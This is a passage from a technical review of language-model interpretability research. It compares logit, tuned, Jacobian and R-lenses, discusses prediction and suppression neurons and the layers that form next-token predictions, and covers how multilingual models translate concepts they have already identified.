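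The model has a universal output format at its last layer because W is fixed, but these results don't establish one at layer 12. They show that a lens can fail because of the data it was fitted on. A researcher who trains a lens on web text and gets poor results on chess notation, for example, can't conclude that the states contain no prediction.

### A map can supply the answer itself

A trained map can also make the opposite error, which is harder to notice. It can learn that states of one kind usually lead to a certain token, and then produce that token before the model has computed it. To complete "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", for instance, a model can first identify Mars and then retrieve its color, red. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses on such a prompt in Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of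 the model's depth onward. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but gave only fragments of words before about 58%.

The paper concludes that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. This example can't prove it, since "red" might really have been in the state at 38%, alongside "Mars". Stronger evidence comes from the first third of the model, where the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens, but gave nearly identical results when the researchers removed its constant, c(l). The whole improvement in those layers therefore came from the lens, because a constant that is the same for every prompt can raise the scores of common tokens but cannot reveal anything about a particular state.

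The researchers also used six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The tuned lens found fewer of these concepts than the other two lenses did, and almost none in two of the sets. This part of the comparison is somewhat unfair because the tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, which in those two sets carried no information about the concept. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the other two at every depth.

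Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed them from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. The lens is therefore unlikely to depend on features the model ignores, but it could still skip ahead to an answer the model hasn't computed yet. For example, removing the information that the text is about the fourth planet would change the output of both the lens and the model, even at a layer where the model had not yet reached "red".

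The same doubt applies to any trained map. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst", and the tuned lens revealed the process six layers earlier than the logit lens did. Some of that difference may come from the tuned lens itself. Similarly, Kaplan's linear map predicted an acceptable token from layer 12 in 61% to 78% of cases, but the model may have settled on one less often by that layer. Of these methods, only the logit lens directly tests whether a state is output-ready, because it adds no trained map.

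### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens avoids training on the model's outputs. Suppose a researcher changes one entry of the hidden state at layer l and position t by a tiny amount and lets the remaining layers run. The final states at that position and at later ones will change slightly. Dividing each change by the size of the original nudge gives a derivative, and the derivatives for every pair of entries form a matrix, the Jacobian. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

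J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over many texts, all positions t, and all t′ from t onward

Jacobian lens = softmax(W norm(J(l) h(l)))

Here h(l, t) is the state after layer l at position t. If J(l) were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives every entry, so there is no need to nudge each one separately. The standard version averages over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and for Sonnet 4.5 it stops one layer short of the end, which slightly reduces noise. A version averaged over only ten texts still found more of the known intermediate concepts than the other two lenses did.

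*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains why a lens built on derivatives should be less prone than one built on regression to showing a word before the model has computed it. In a simplified case, one entry of a middle state is 1 when the text is about Michael Jordan and 0 otherwise, and a later layer adds "basketball" only if the entry is above 0.5. Across many texts, the entry predicts "basketball" perfectly, so a regression gives it a slope of 1, and a lens built on that regression shows the word before the later layer has added it. But a tiny change from 0 or 1 never crosses 0.5, so the derivative is zero in both cases and the Jacobian lens does not show the word.

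This also illustrates a limitation of derivatives, which give only a first-order approximation. The entry does cause the model to add "basketball", but the Jacobian lens misses this because the effect depends on a large change.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two approaches agree if the final state depends smoothly on the middle state alone and the middle states follow a Gaussian distribution. The average Jacobian then equals the slope that a least-squares regression would find. The two can differ in the Jordan example because an entry that is always 0 or 1 is far from Gaussian. Yan and colleagues count such a difference as an error in the Jacobian lens because their goal is the best linear prediction of the final state, but it may be an advantage for someone who wants to know what the middle state contains now. Real final states also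 depend on the rest of the text. A regression slope can reflect anything there that correlates with the middle state, whereas a derivative at one position keeps the other positions' states at that layer fixed.

### What its readings mean

The Jacobian lens found more of the intermediate concepts than the logit lens did on all six sets of prompts, though the difference was modest on two of them. On questions that need two steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction for the same word.

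The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and through most of the model it was further from the final output than even the logit lens. This is because it averages over later positions, so it gives a high score to words the model tends to say at some point, whether or not they come next. According to the review, a version limited to the current position was only mildly better than the logit lens at finding intermediates, so most of the gain comes from the later tokens. A word's high rank in the Jacobian lens is therefore weak evidence that a state is output-ready.

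In some cases the choice of lens makes little difference. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a question to Gemma-3-4B whose answer is "Canberra", with "Australia" as an intermediate step. At the question mark, the Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, and the logit lens from layer 27. Both lenses ranked it first long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

### Words of more than one token

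The Jacobian lens ends in the model's own unembedding, so it can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. For a prompt about photosynthesis, the best result Anthropic's researchers got was "phot".

The researchers tried to handle words with several tokens by building a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for how much states normally vary in each direction. This gives each word one direction, however many tokens it has. On 126 two-step questions, the Jacobian lens did much worse when the intermediate concept had more tokens, while the template lens stayed about equally accurate. But the template lens is fitted to states that precede a known word, much as the tuned lens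 is fitted to known outputs, and it too sometimes returned the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

### What the average hides

Averaging turns millions of different Jacobians into one matrix. A feature that raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it in others may nearly cancel out in that matrix, even if it has a strong effect each time. Features with steady effects tend to remain. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found on several open models that the lens's directions had more consistent effects across contexts and later tokens than random directions did.

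Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in the average and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbor, and others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, much of the text. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest values made the lens significantly better at finding the right intermediate concept, so the other positions had apparently been adding noise.

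A linear map can be far more accurate if it has to work for only one input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) changes how derivatives are computed so that, for a given text, the resulting linear map reproduces the model's output almost exactly. This worked for models including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. But each text needs its own map, so this accuracy doesn't reveal a format that different texts share.

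### Why early layers look like noise

In roughly the first third of a model, the Jacobian lens mostly gives noise. Either these layers contain nothing the model could express in text, or they are too far from the output for the lens to decode. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the linear approximation had larger errors at layers further from the output, which supports the second explanation.

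Blank and colleagues tested this more directly in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. Their R-lens is a Jacobian lens whose backward pass treats some quantities as constants, such as the length by which normalization divides the state, so that fewer errors build up across layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it from layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens did not show it there at any layer. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, the R-lens changes the map but not the vocabulary, so it is still limited to single tokens.

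To test whether the R-lens also skips ahead, Blank and colleagues removed its directions for the intermediate concepts from the models' states on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models tested, accuracy fell much more than when they removed the Jacobian or logit lens's directions. At least some of the noise in early layers therefore comes from the Jacobian lens, and those layers contain concepts that the model later uses. But the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models. The Jacobian lens may work less well on small or old models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce it on GPT-2, the model for which the logit lens was introduced.

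## The layers that turn features into a next-token prediction

A lens replaces the upper layers of a model with a single map, but the model itself gets from features to logits through many small additions. Because the final hidden state is the sum of these additions, a researcher can calculate how much each one contributes directly to the logits. If r is the root mean square of the final state and W′ is the unembedding with RMSNorm's learned constants multiplied in, then

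z = (W′h(0) + W′u(1) + … + W′u(L)) / r

where u(k) is again the update from layer k. An update can raise the right token's score or lower the scores of its rivals. It can also do neither and still matter, because higher layers may read it and write something more useful to the unembedding.

### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

Much of each update comes from the MLP's thousands of neurons. Neuron i adds a fixed vector w(i) scaled by its activation a(i), so its direct effect on the logits is a(i)W′w(i)/r. Because the vector W′w(i) has one entry per token and is the same for every text, a researcher can tell from the weights alone which tokens' logits the neuron raises or lowers.

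Some neurons strongly affect a small set of tokens and hardly affect the rest. A prediction neuron raises the logits of the tokens in its set, and a suppression neuron lowers them. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee et al., 2024) identifies both kinds using the kurtosis and skew of W′w(i). Kurtosis is high when a few extreme entries account for most of the spread. Skew is positive if the extremes lie mainly above the average and negative if they lie mainly below it. A neuron that raises the logits of 50 out of 50,000 tokens by one unit and leaves the others unchanged has a kurtosis of about 1,000 and a skew of about 32, compared with 3 and 0 for a bell curve. A neuron that lowers the same 50 logits by one unit has the same kurtosis and a skew of about −32.

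The three-token example shows why a model needs both prediction and suppression neurons. Copying the signal into the second coordinate, as a prediction neuron might, left "the" ahead of "yes". A suppression neuron with the vector (−1, 0, 0) and an activation of 3 would cancel the 3 in the first coordinate that favored "the".

Lad and colleagues counted these neurons in 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle layers, were most common at about 85% of the model's depth, and then became rarer. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. The logit lens's output approached the final output fastest where prediction neurons were becoming more common. The share of both types varied greatly between models. In the best Phi models, prediction neurons reached nearly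 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, five to eight times the share in GPT-2.

These counts have two weaknesses. First, W′ can only detect neurons that write in the final layer's format. A neuron in layer 5 could promote "Paris" in layer 5's format, for later layers to translate, but its entries in W′w(i) might look random. So the rise in prediction neurons halfway through the model may partly reflect the change of format that makes the logit lens fail in early layers. Second, neurons are labeled as if their activations were always positive. In Llama and Qwen models, activations can also be negative, and a "suppression" neuron promotes its tokens when its activation is negative.

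Some further evidence about where this happens comes from looped models, which run one block of layers several times and then a final block once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that in most such models the prediction and suppression neurons are in the final block, but in one, Ouro, they are in the repeated block.

Lad and colleagues also tested whether these neurons carry more information as a group. They ran GPT-2 XL on 24-token passages and trained probes on its neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and they did about as well as the model. This makes sense if a neuron that lowers "-ing" tokens is active mainly when such a token would be wrong. Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model. This shows that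 the information is spread over many neurons, but the model may not combine them as the probe does.

### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

The same researchers proposed that models work in four stages, based partly on experiments in which they deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighboring layers. They compared the output with the normal model's on a million tokens of text. Across the models, 72% to 95% of the top predictions stayed the same. The middle layers were the least sensitive, while changing the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. If two layers can be swapped, neither can depend much on the other's output, and both must be able to work with input in much the same format.

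In the first stage, detokenization, early layers join the pieces of words and names into units. These layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. For example, one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B passes information from the earlier pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece.

The second stage, feature engineering, adds meaning but makes little progress toward predicting the next token. Lad and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "river bank" and "robbed bank". The probe's accuracy peaked in the middle of the model, where the logit lens still spread its probability over many tokens. The meaning was therefore linearly decodable but far from output-ready.

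Prediction neurons mark the third stage, which the paper calls prediction ensembling because many neurons contribute to the same token. In the fourth stage, residual sharpening, suppression neurons dominate and the output narrows to fewer tokens. If late layers sharpen the prediction, running them twice should sharpen it further. The researchers ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating layers this way in the second half of the model made the output more concentrated than usual, and doing so at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

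The four stages describe averages over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues note that several may overlap in one layer. How well the model performs without a layer is also weak evidence of what that layer does. Deleting one prediction layer may barely affect the model because neighboring layers promote the same tokens, so deleting many layers at once is a harsher test.

### Guesses before the context arrives

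Some lenses already give plausible candidates for the next token in the first few layers, so a middle layer has something to build on when it begins to promote tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. Those ten tokens account for only about a third of the model's final choices, and about 80% of the early picks changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

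The early guesses may reflect the lens more than the model. Gupta and colleagues explain them by noting that a common word is the best guess when there is almost no information about the text, but the same is true for a lens that has to predict the output from an early state. In Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's entire advantage in early layers came from a constant that is the same for every prompt. Gupta and colleagues tested for this bias by training a lens with a thousand times fewer updates from the most common token, and that token still dominated the early-layer guesses. This result makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show that later layers use the early guesses.

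The same caution applies to the finding that easy words take fewer layers to predict. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, the tuned lens first ranked determiners such as "the" at the top around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. A lens that nearly always predicts common words will be right early whenever the answer is a common word, so the gap probably overstates the difference in computation.

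Factual answers are a better test because they are rarely among the most common tokens. When the answer was a single token, it first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. When the answer had several tokens, the first token did so at about layer 25 in both models. Later tokens reached the top rank at earlier layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first, second and third tokens reached it at about layers 27, 20 and 12. Once the model has written "New", the input makes "York" likely.

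Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained similar lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After a single layer, the trained lens's top token already matched the model's final prediction at 28% to 33% of positions, compared with about 1% for the logit lens in the early layers. They conclude that the early layers contain the final prediction among several candidates, in a format the unembedding cannot use. But the trained lens may be making the prediction itself. After "United", it can predict "States" from the identity of the last token, even if the model has not yet computed any prediction.

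### When the last token takes over

Interventions avoid this problem because they test what the model uses. In the calendar experiment, Haim and McNamee gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B all 144 combinations of twelve starting months and twelve intervals. When the choice was limited to month names, the models picked the right one 95%, 85% and 70% of the time, respectively. To change the starting month from March to June at a given layer, the researchers subtracted the average state at "March" from the average state at "June" and added the difference to the state at "March". To change the answer directly, they did the same with states at the last token, grouped by the month the model was about to name. They measured success by how far the new answer's logit rose relative to the old one's.

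Edits to the interval and edits to the starting month both worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. After that, edits to the last token worked instead. This change shows roughly when attention has finished moving the relevant information to the last token. Changing the word "March" after that point doesn't affect the answer because later layers no longer use it for this answer. The state at the last token can then contain the answer without being output-ready, since a third of the layers still have to run.

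Gupta and colleagues found a similar changeover with a different intervention. They took Pythia-6.9B's state at the answer position of a task whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. Past a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The tuned lens predicted the location of this change well. In its predictions, the valid options reached the top ranks within the first half of the model, while the choice among them continued through the second half.

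Haim and McNamee also asked which property of a late state determines the prediction. They compared pairs of states at different words in Wikipedia sentences and measured how much the model's predictions differed. The angle between two states was unrelated to this difference in early layers, but in late layers, states at smaller angles tended to lead to more similar predictions. Straight-line distance had no stable relationship with the predictions at any depth, because it also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

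Haim and McNamee then edited the angle and length of the last token's state separately in the calendar task. Turning the state toward another answer while keeping its length changed the answer in the late layers. Changing only the length did not change the answer in any layer. They explain this by the softmax, since a longer state scales all the logits together, which makes the output sharper without changing their order. However, these models have a final RMSNorm that removes the length, so a length-only edit at the last layer cannot change even the sharpness. In lower layers, length can still matter indirectly, because a longer state is harder for later updates to turn.

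Pure angle edits to the starting month failed at every depth, although adding the difference vector had worked. The month was probably not encoded in the vector's length, because each layer normalizes its input. The angle edit replaces the whole direction with an average, which may erase other details that the model needs at that position. At the last token, little else matters by the final third of the model, so the same replacement does less damage.

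### Turning toward the unembedding

The answer is still in the wrong format after it moves to the last token. Lombardo and colleagues looked for the layers that change the format by examining their lenses. Each lens adds a correction, A(l)h(l), to the hidden state before the output layer. The singular value decomposition of A(l) gives the directions in the hidden state that the correction depends on most. They compared these directions between neighboring layers using a similarity score that is 1 for identical sets of directions and 0 for orthogonal sets.

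The similarity rose over the early layers, stayed fairly level through the middle, and fell near the end. Lombardo and colleagues placed a boundary at each bend. On average, the first phase covered 19.8% of the depth, the second 59.0% and the third 21.2%. Their method looks for one bend in each half of the model, so it would find three phases in almost any curve of this kind. The case for a real change rests more on the other measurements:

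| Measurement | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|
| Final token ranked first by the logit lens | 3% to 10% | 30% to 50% |
| Size of the layers' updates | Grows slowly | Grows sharply, up to tenfold |
| Number of directions in the updates | Highest | Lower in seven of eight models |
| Larger contributor | Attention and MLPs about equal | MLPs |

In the second phase, the trained lens became much more accurate, reaching about 56%, while the logit lens barely improved. These layers mostly seem to determine which candidate will win without putting it in a form the unembedding can use. The part of the conversion that the logit lens detects happens in the last phase. There, the MLPs make large updates along a few directions, which Lombardo and colleagues interpret as writing the winner along the direction that the unembedding uses for it. The evidence is correlational because they didn't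 alter any of these updates.

The Jacobian lens also shows a late change. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Sonnet 4.5 into three bands according to what the lens finds. Up to about 38% of the depth, it finds little that makes sense. From 38% to 92%, it finds concepts that often persist over several tokens and are not necessarily about to appear in the text. In the last 8%, its top words become the model's predictions for the next token.

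In one test, the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers. In the final layers, it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word.

The researchers based the bands on several statistics. The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token was near zero in most early layers, rose slowly through the middle band and jumped in the last few layers. Its top word also stopped persisting from one position to the next. Part of this late change follows from how the lens works, because the average Jacobian at the last layer is the identity matrix and the lens must therefore agree with the output there. The test can only show how late the agreement comes.

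The lower boundary is less certain, because the R-lens produced meaningful words in layers where the Jacobian lens produced noise. A test that uses no lens supports a change near 38% depth. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the hidden state varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% onward, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other, switching abruptly between them. This is evidence that the model settles on one meaning for an ambiguous word at this depth, but it doesn't show that the model starts preparing the next token there.

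### Late layers mostly serve the current token

If the upper layers convert information for output, skipping them should change the prediction at the current position but have little effect on later positions. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B with math word problems. They skipped one layer at every position up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the positions after it. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected those later positions, while skipping one in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half was still about as important as the first for the prediction at the current position.

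The updates to the hidden state also changed near the middle of the model. They became much smaller relative to the hidden state, especially those from attention, and grew again only in the last few layers. Updates in much of the first half pointed partly against the existing state, which removes some of its contents, while those in the second half pointed partly along it, which strengthens its contents. The logit lens's output also began to approach the final output near the middle.

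This is compatible with suppression neurons in late layers, because the direction of a whole update is an average over everything the layer writes, and even a small component against one rival token can strongly affect the ranking. It is also compatible with the large updates in Lombardo and colleagues' last phase. Csordás and colleagues divided each update by the size of the state, which grows with depth, and they also found larger contributions at the very end.

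They argue that using half the model for this refinement is wasteful, since for many purposes only the top few probabilities matter. If the upper half were doing further reasoning, harder problems should use it more. They found no such increase for harder math problems or for questions that take more steps, with 20 examples at each level. Gupta and colleagues found that harder tokens need more layers. The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues measured when a particular token reaches the top rank, while the other study measured how high in the model the computation for later tokens extends.

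Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest one reason for the pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that models trained to predict only the answers to math questions used more of their layers to work on the answer than models trained to predict both the questions and the answers. A model can't predict the exact wording of a question, so it must spread its probability over many continuations, and this may take up layers it could otherwise use for computation.

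It is less clear what a deeper model does with its extra layers. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B model. States matched best at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had stretched the same computation over more layers. Lombardo and colleagues found that mostly the middle phase stretches. In the Qwen2.5 family, each additional layer added 0.89 layers to the middle phase and none to the last phase. In OLMo 2, each additional layer added 0.62 layers to the middle phase and 0.11 to the last.

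These findings conflict if the last phase is also supposed to lengthen in deeper models, but the linear maps may not be precise enough to show whether it does. If the last six layers did the conversion in both a 28-layer and a 48-layer model, the conversion would start at 79% of the depth in the first and 88% in the second, a small departure from a match at equal relative depth. The maps also compare the whole hidden state, most of which may have nothing to do with the next token.

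### Why the starting points differ

Taken together, these experiments place the start of conversion anywhere from the middle of the model to just before its end.

| Source | What changes | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Prediction neurons appear and the logit lens narrows its choice | About 50% |
| Csordás and colleagues | Layers stop affecting later positions | About 50% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Valid options have reached the top ranks | By about 50% |
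| Haim and McNamee | Edits to the last token take over from edits to the question | About 67% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | The directions used by a trained lens begin to shift toward the final format | About 79% |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | The Jacobian lens switches to the next token | About 92% |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different events in a gradual process. Information can reach the last token before the model has selected an answer, and the model can select an answer before the unembedding can decode it. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. One layer may bring "Australia" to the last position, another may make cities more likely than other words, and later ones may raise "Canberra" above "Sydney". Any of these steps could count as the start of conversion.

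The estimate of which layer forms the next-token prediction also depends on the lens. The Jacobian lens is likely to give a late estimate, because the next token has to become very strong before it outranks words that the model may say later. The tuned lens tends to give an estimate that is too early, because it skips ahead to the model's final prediction.

Differences between the models add to the spread. The 92% comes from Sonnet 4.5, while most of the other figures come from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. If the last phase takes about the same number of layers whatever the model's depth, as in Qwen2.5, it will begin at a higher percentage of the depth in a deeper model. The text also matters, since a calendar sum requires a calculation, while the second half of a common name may need very little. Separating these causes would require running all the tests on one model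 and one set of prompts, which none of these papers does.

Measured with the logit lens, the direct test of output readiness, the conversion of features into a next-token prediction starts around the middle layers and is far from complete at the start of the last fifth. Even within that last fifth, the lens's top token matches the model's final token only 30% to 50% of the time on average.

### What conversion discards

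The last layer's state is best for predicting the next token, but often not for other purposes. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested states from every layer of several models as embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. The 32 tasks came from a standard benchmark and included sorting texts by topic, grouping similar texts and ranking search results. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had earlier reported a gain of at least 2% for three kinds of model, also on 32 tasks.

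The best layer is sometimes higher. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance rose toward the middle layers, fell, and recovered near the top. The highest scores were usually in the last few layers, but not consistently in the very last. In both accounts, the final layer is often not the best choice, but they differ on how far below it the best layer is.

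Two film reviews illustrate why the last layer does worse. One reads "I loved it and would recommend it to", and the other reads "I hated it and would not recommend it to". Either could continue with "anyone", so the two final states should be similar for predicting the next token, but sorting the reviews by sentiment requires them to be different. Two texts with the same meaning can also need different final states if one breaks off before a noun and the other before a comma.

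Skean and colleagues attribute the effect to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict what comes next. Of the five image models they compared, the four trained in other ways improved up to their last layer, while AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, did best in its intermediate layers. But BERT's intermediate layers also outperformed its last one, and BERT is trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. So the cause may be broader than autoregressive training and affect any model whose last layers have to prepare a specific output.

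One of the four image models, MAE, supports this broader explanation. It learns to reconstruct missing patches with a separate decoder, which researchers remove before using the model for other tasks. Its last remaining layer is therefore more like a middle layer of a language model, which comes before the layers that turn features into a prediction.

Information can remain in a hidden state even when that state makes a worse embedding. To remove information, a layer has to add its opposite. Perhaps more often, a layer leaves the information in place and adds something much larger. The larger component then dominates any comparison of whole vectors, as in grouping similar texts, but a probe can still find the smaller one. Some information does become harder to read linearly, as the word-meaning probe's drop in accuracy in late layers shows. But probes could still read list counts from the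 last layer, even when the models answered wrongly.

When the last layers lose a feature, the model can still use it at later tokens. Through the key-value cache, a later token's middle layers can use what the middle layers computed for the film review, even if the final state was mostly about "anyone". This is consistent with the finding that skipping upper layers hardly affects later positions. The loss mainly affects a researcher or program that has only the last layer's state.

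## Answers held for another language or a later token

Sometimes a hidden state contains the right answer, but the model must write it in another form or at a later step. If a user asks in Spanish for the capital of the United Kingdom, a state that favors "London" has the right city, but the correct word in the reply is "Londres". If the model writes 578 one digit at a time, it must write "5" first, even if the state already contains the 7 and the 8.

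In both cases, the model may not have computed the answer. The input often makes an answer easy to predict, so a probe or a trained lens can predict it from traces of the question in the hidden state. A control is needed to test whether the model had already computed the answer, and the experiments below differ mainly in how good their controls are.

### The request for a language and the words in it

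Researchers who applied the logit lens to multilingual prompts found that middle layers often favor the English word for an answer, and only layers near the end favor the word in the requested language. But *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cautions that these results aren't direct evidence that the model uses the English word.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested the causal effects of hidden states by copying them between two runs of Llama 2 7B. One prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They took the state at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it at the same layer and position in the second.

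| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

At layer 12, the copied state already contains the request for Italian but not yet the book, so later layers still fetch "lemon" from the second prompt. The language therefore reaches the last token before the concept. This is compatible with the logit lens results, because a state can encode that the answer should be in Italian without encoding the Italian word. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual questions found the opposite order.

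They then tested whether the concept is separate from any language. They recorded the state at the word for "book" in prompts with five different input languages, averaged the five, and inserted the average in place of the state for "lemon". The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when it received a state from a single prompt. If each state had held a language-specific version of the concept, averaging them should have made the concept less clear. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain. The result held in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

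Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the last-token state from the good run into the bad one. They also copied in the state from a good translation of a different sentence, as a control to separate the content of an answer from a general signal to answer well.

When the good run was translating into English, copying its state switched most outputs to English from about layer 16 of 34. At that layer, it made no difference whether the state came from the matching sentence or another one. One layer later, the matching state began to improve the translation, while a state from another sentence made it worse. The difference was larger on multiple-choice reading questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. At layer 17, copying the matching state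 raised accuracy to 71%, while states from other questions left it at about 26%, close to chance. So by layer 17 the state contains something specific to the question that leads to the right answer.

Requests for languages other than English mostly took effect later, at layers 22 to 24, and less often. Swapping Norwegian for Swedish worked in at most 12% of cases. Later layers can still attend to the name of the language in the prompt, which may undo the swap. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, though Llama's transitions were more gradual.

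They conclude that the models first adopt English by default. The copying experiment supports this only weakly, because the states that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. The main evidence that a model passes through English before producing Swedish comes from the logit lens.

### The translation barrier

If models find a concept before putting it into words, some wrong answers in less common languages may come from the second step alone. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that this step accounts for a large share of the failures.

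They tested the idea on single words, starting with 400 English words split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They used Google Translate to collect translations and synonyms in every language of the study. Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then translated the words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, for a total of 108 language pairs. Both models officially support Spanish and Hindi but not Telugu.

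To see whether a model had found the concept, the researchers applied the logit lens to the last ten layers. A word counted as understood if any layer before the final one gave a listed translation in any language except the source language. It counted as translated if the final output matched a listed word in the target language. The share of failures due to translation is then

(words understood − words translated) / words not translated

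If a model understands 80 words out of 100 and translates 40, the share is 40/60, or about 67%.

This share was above half for 65% of the language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama. It was highest for target languages with little training data, reaching 91% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama. The averages over all target languages depend strongly on the source language:

| Source language | Words understood, Aya | Failures due to translation, Aya | Failures due to translation, Llama |
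|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

When the source language was Telugu, Aya usually failed to identify the concept behind the word, so its last layers had little to translate. From Telugu to Cebuano, this happened for 74% of the words. Llama did better with Telugu, although it officially supports fewer languages.

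In the middle layers, English made up 31% of the correct intermediate words in Aya and 49% in Llama, and most of the rest were in other widely used languages. In a smaller test on four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced about as many correct intermediate words as the 8-billion one and translated more of them, but translation still caused a large share of its failures.

The measure probably overstates the role of translation. An intermediate answer can match in any of several layers and dozens of languages, while the final answer is checked only once, in one language. A correct Marathi synonym missing from Google's list counts as a translation failure. A Spanish word that the model copies can count as understood if English spells it the same way, as with "animal". The measure can also understate the role of translation, because the lens can miss words of several tokens.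 At each step, the researchers fed the model its own final output, so a middle layer would have to continue an English word after the first piece of a Marathi one.

The input in this task already contains the concept, so a model that turns "gato" into "cat" has understood the question and has nothing else to work out. The study therefore shows that models often understand a word they cannot translate, but it does not show how often they solve a harder problem and then fail to express the solution.

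### When the model has to recall a fact

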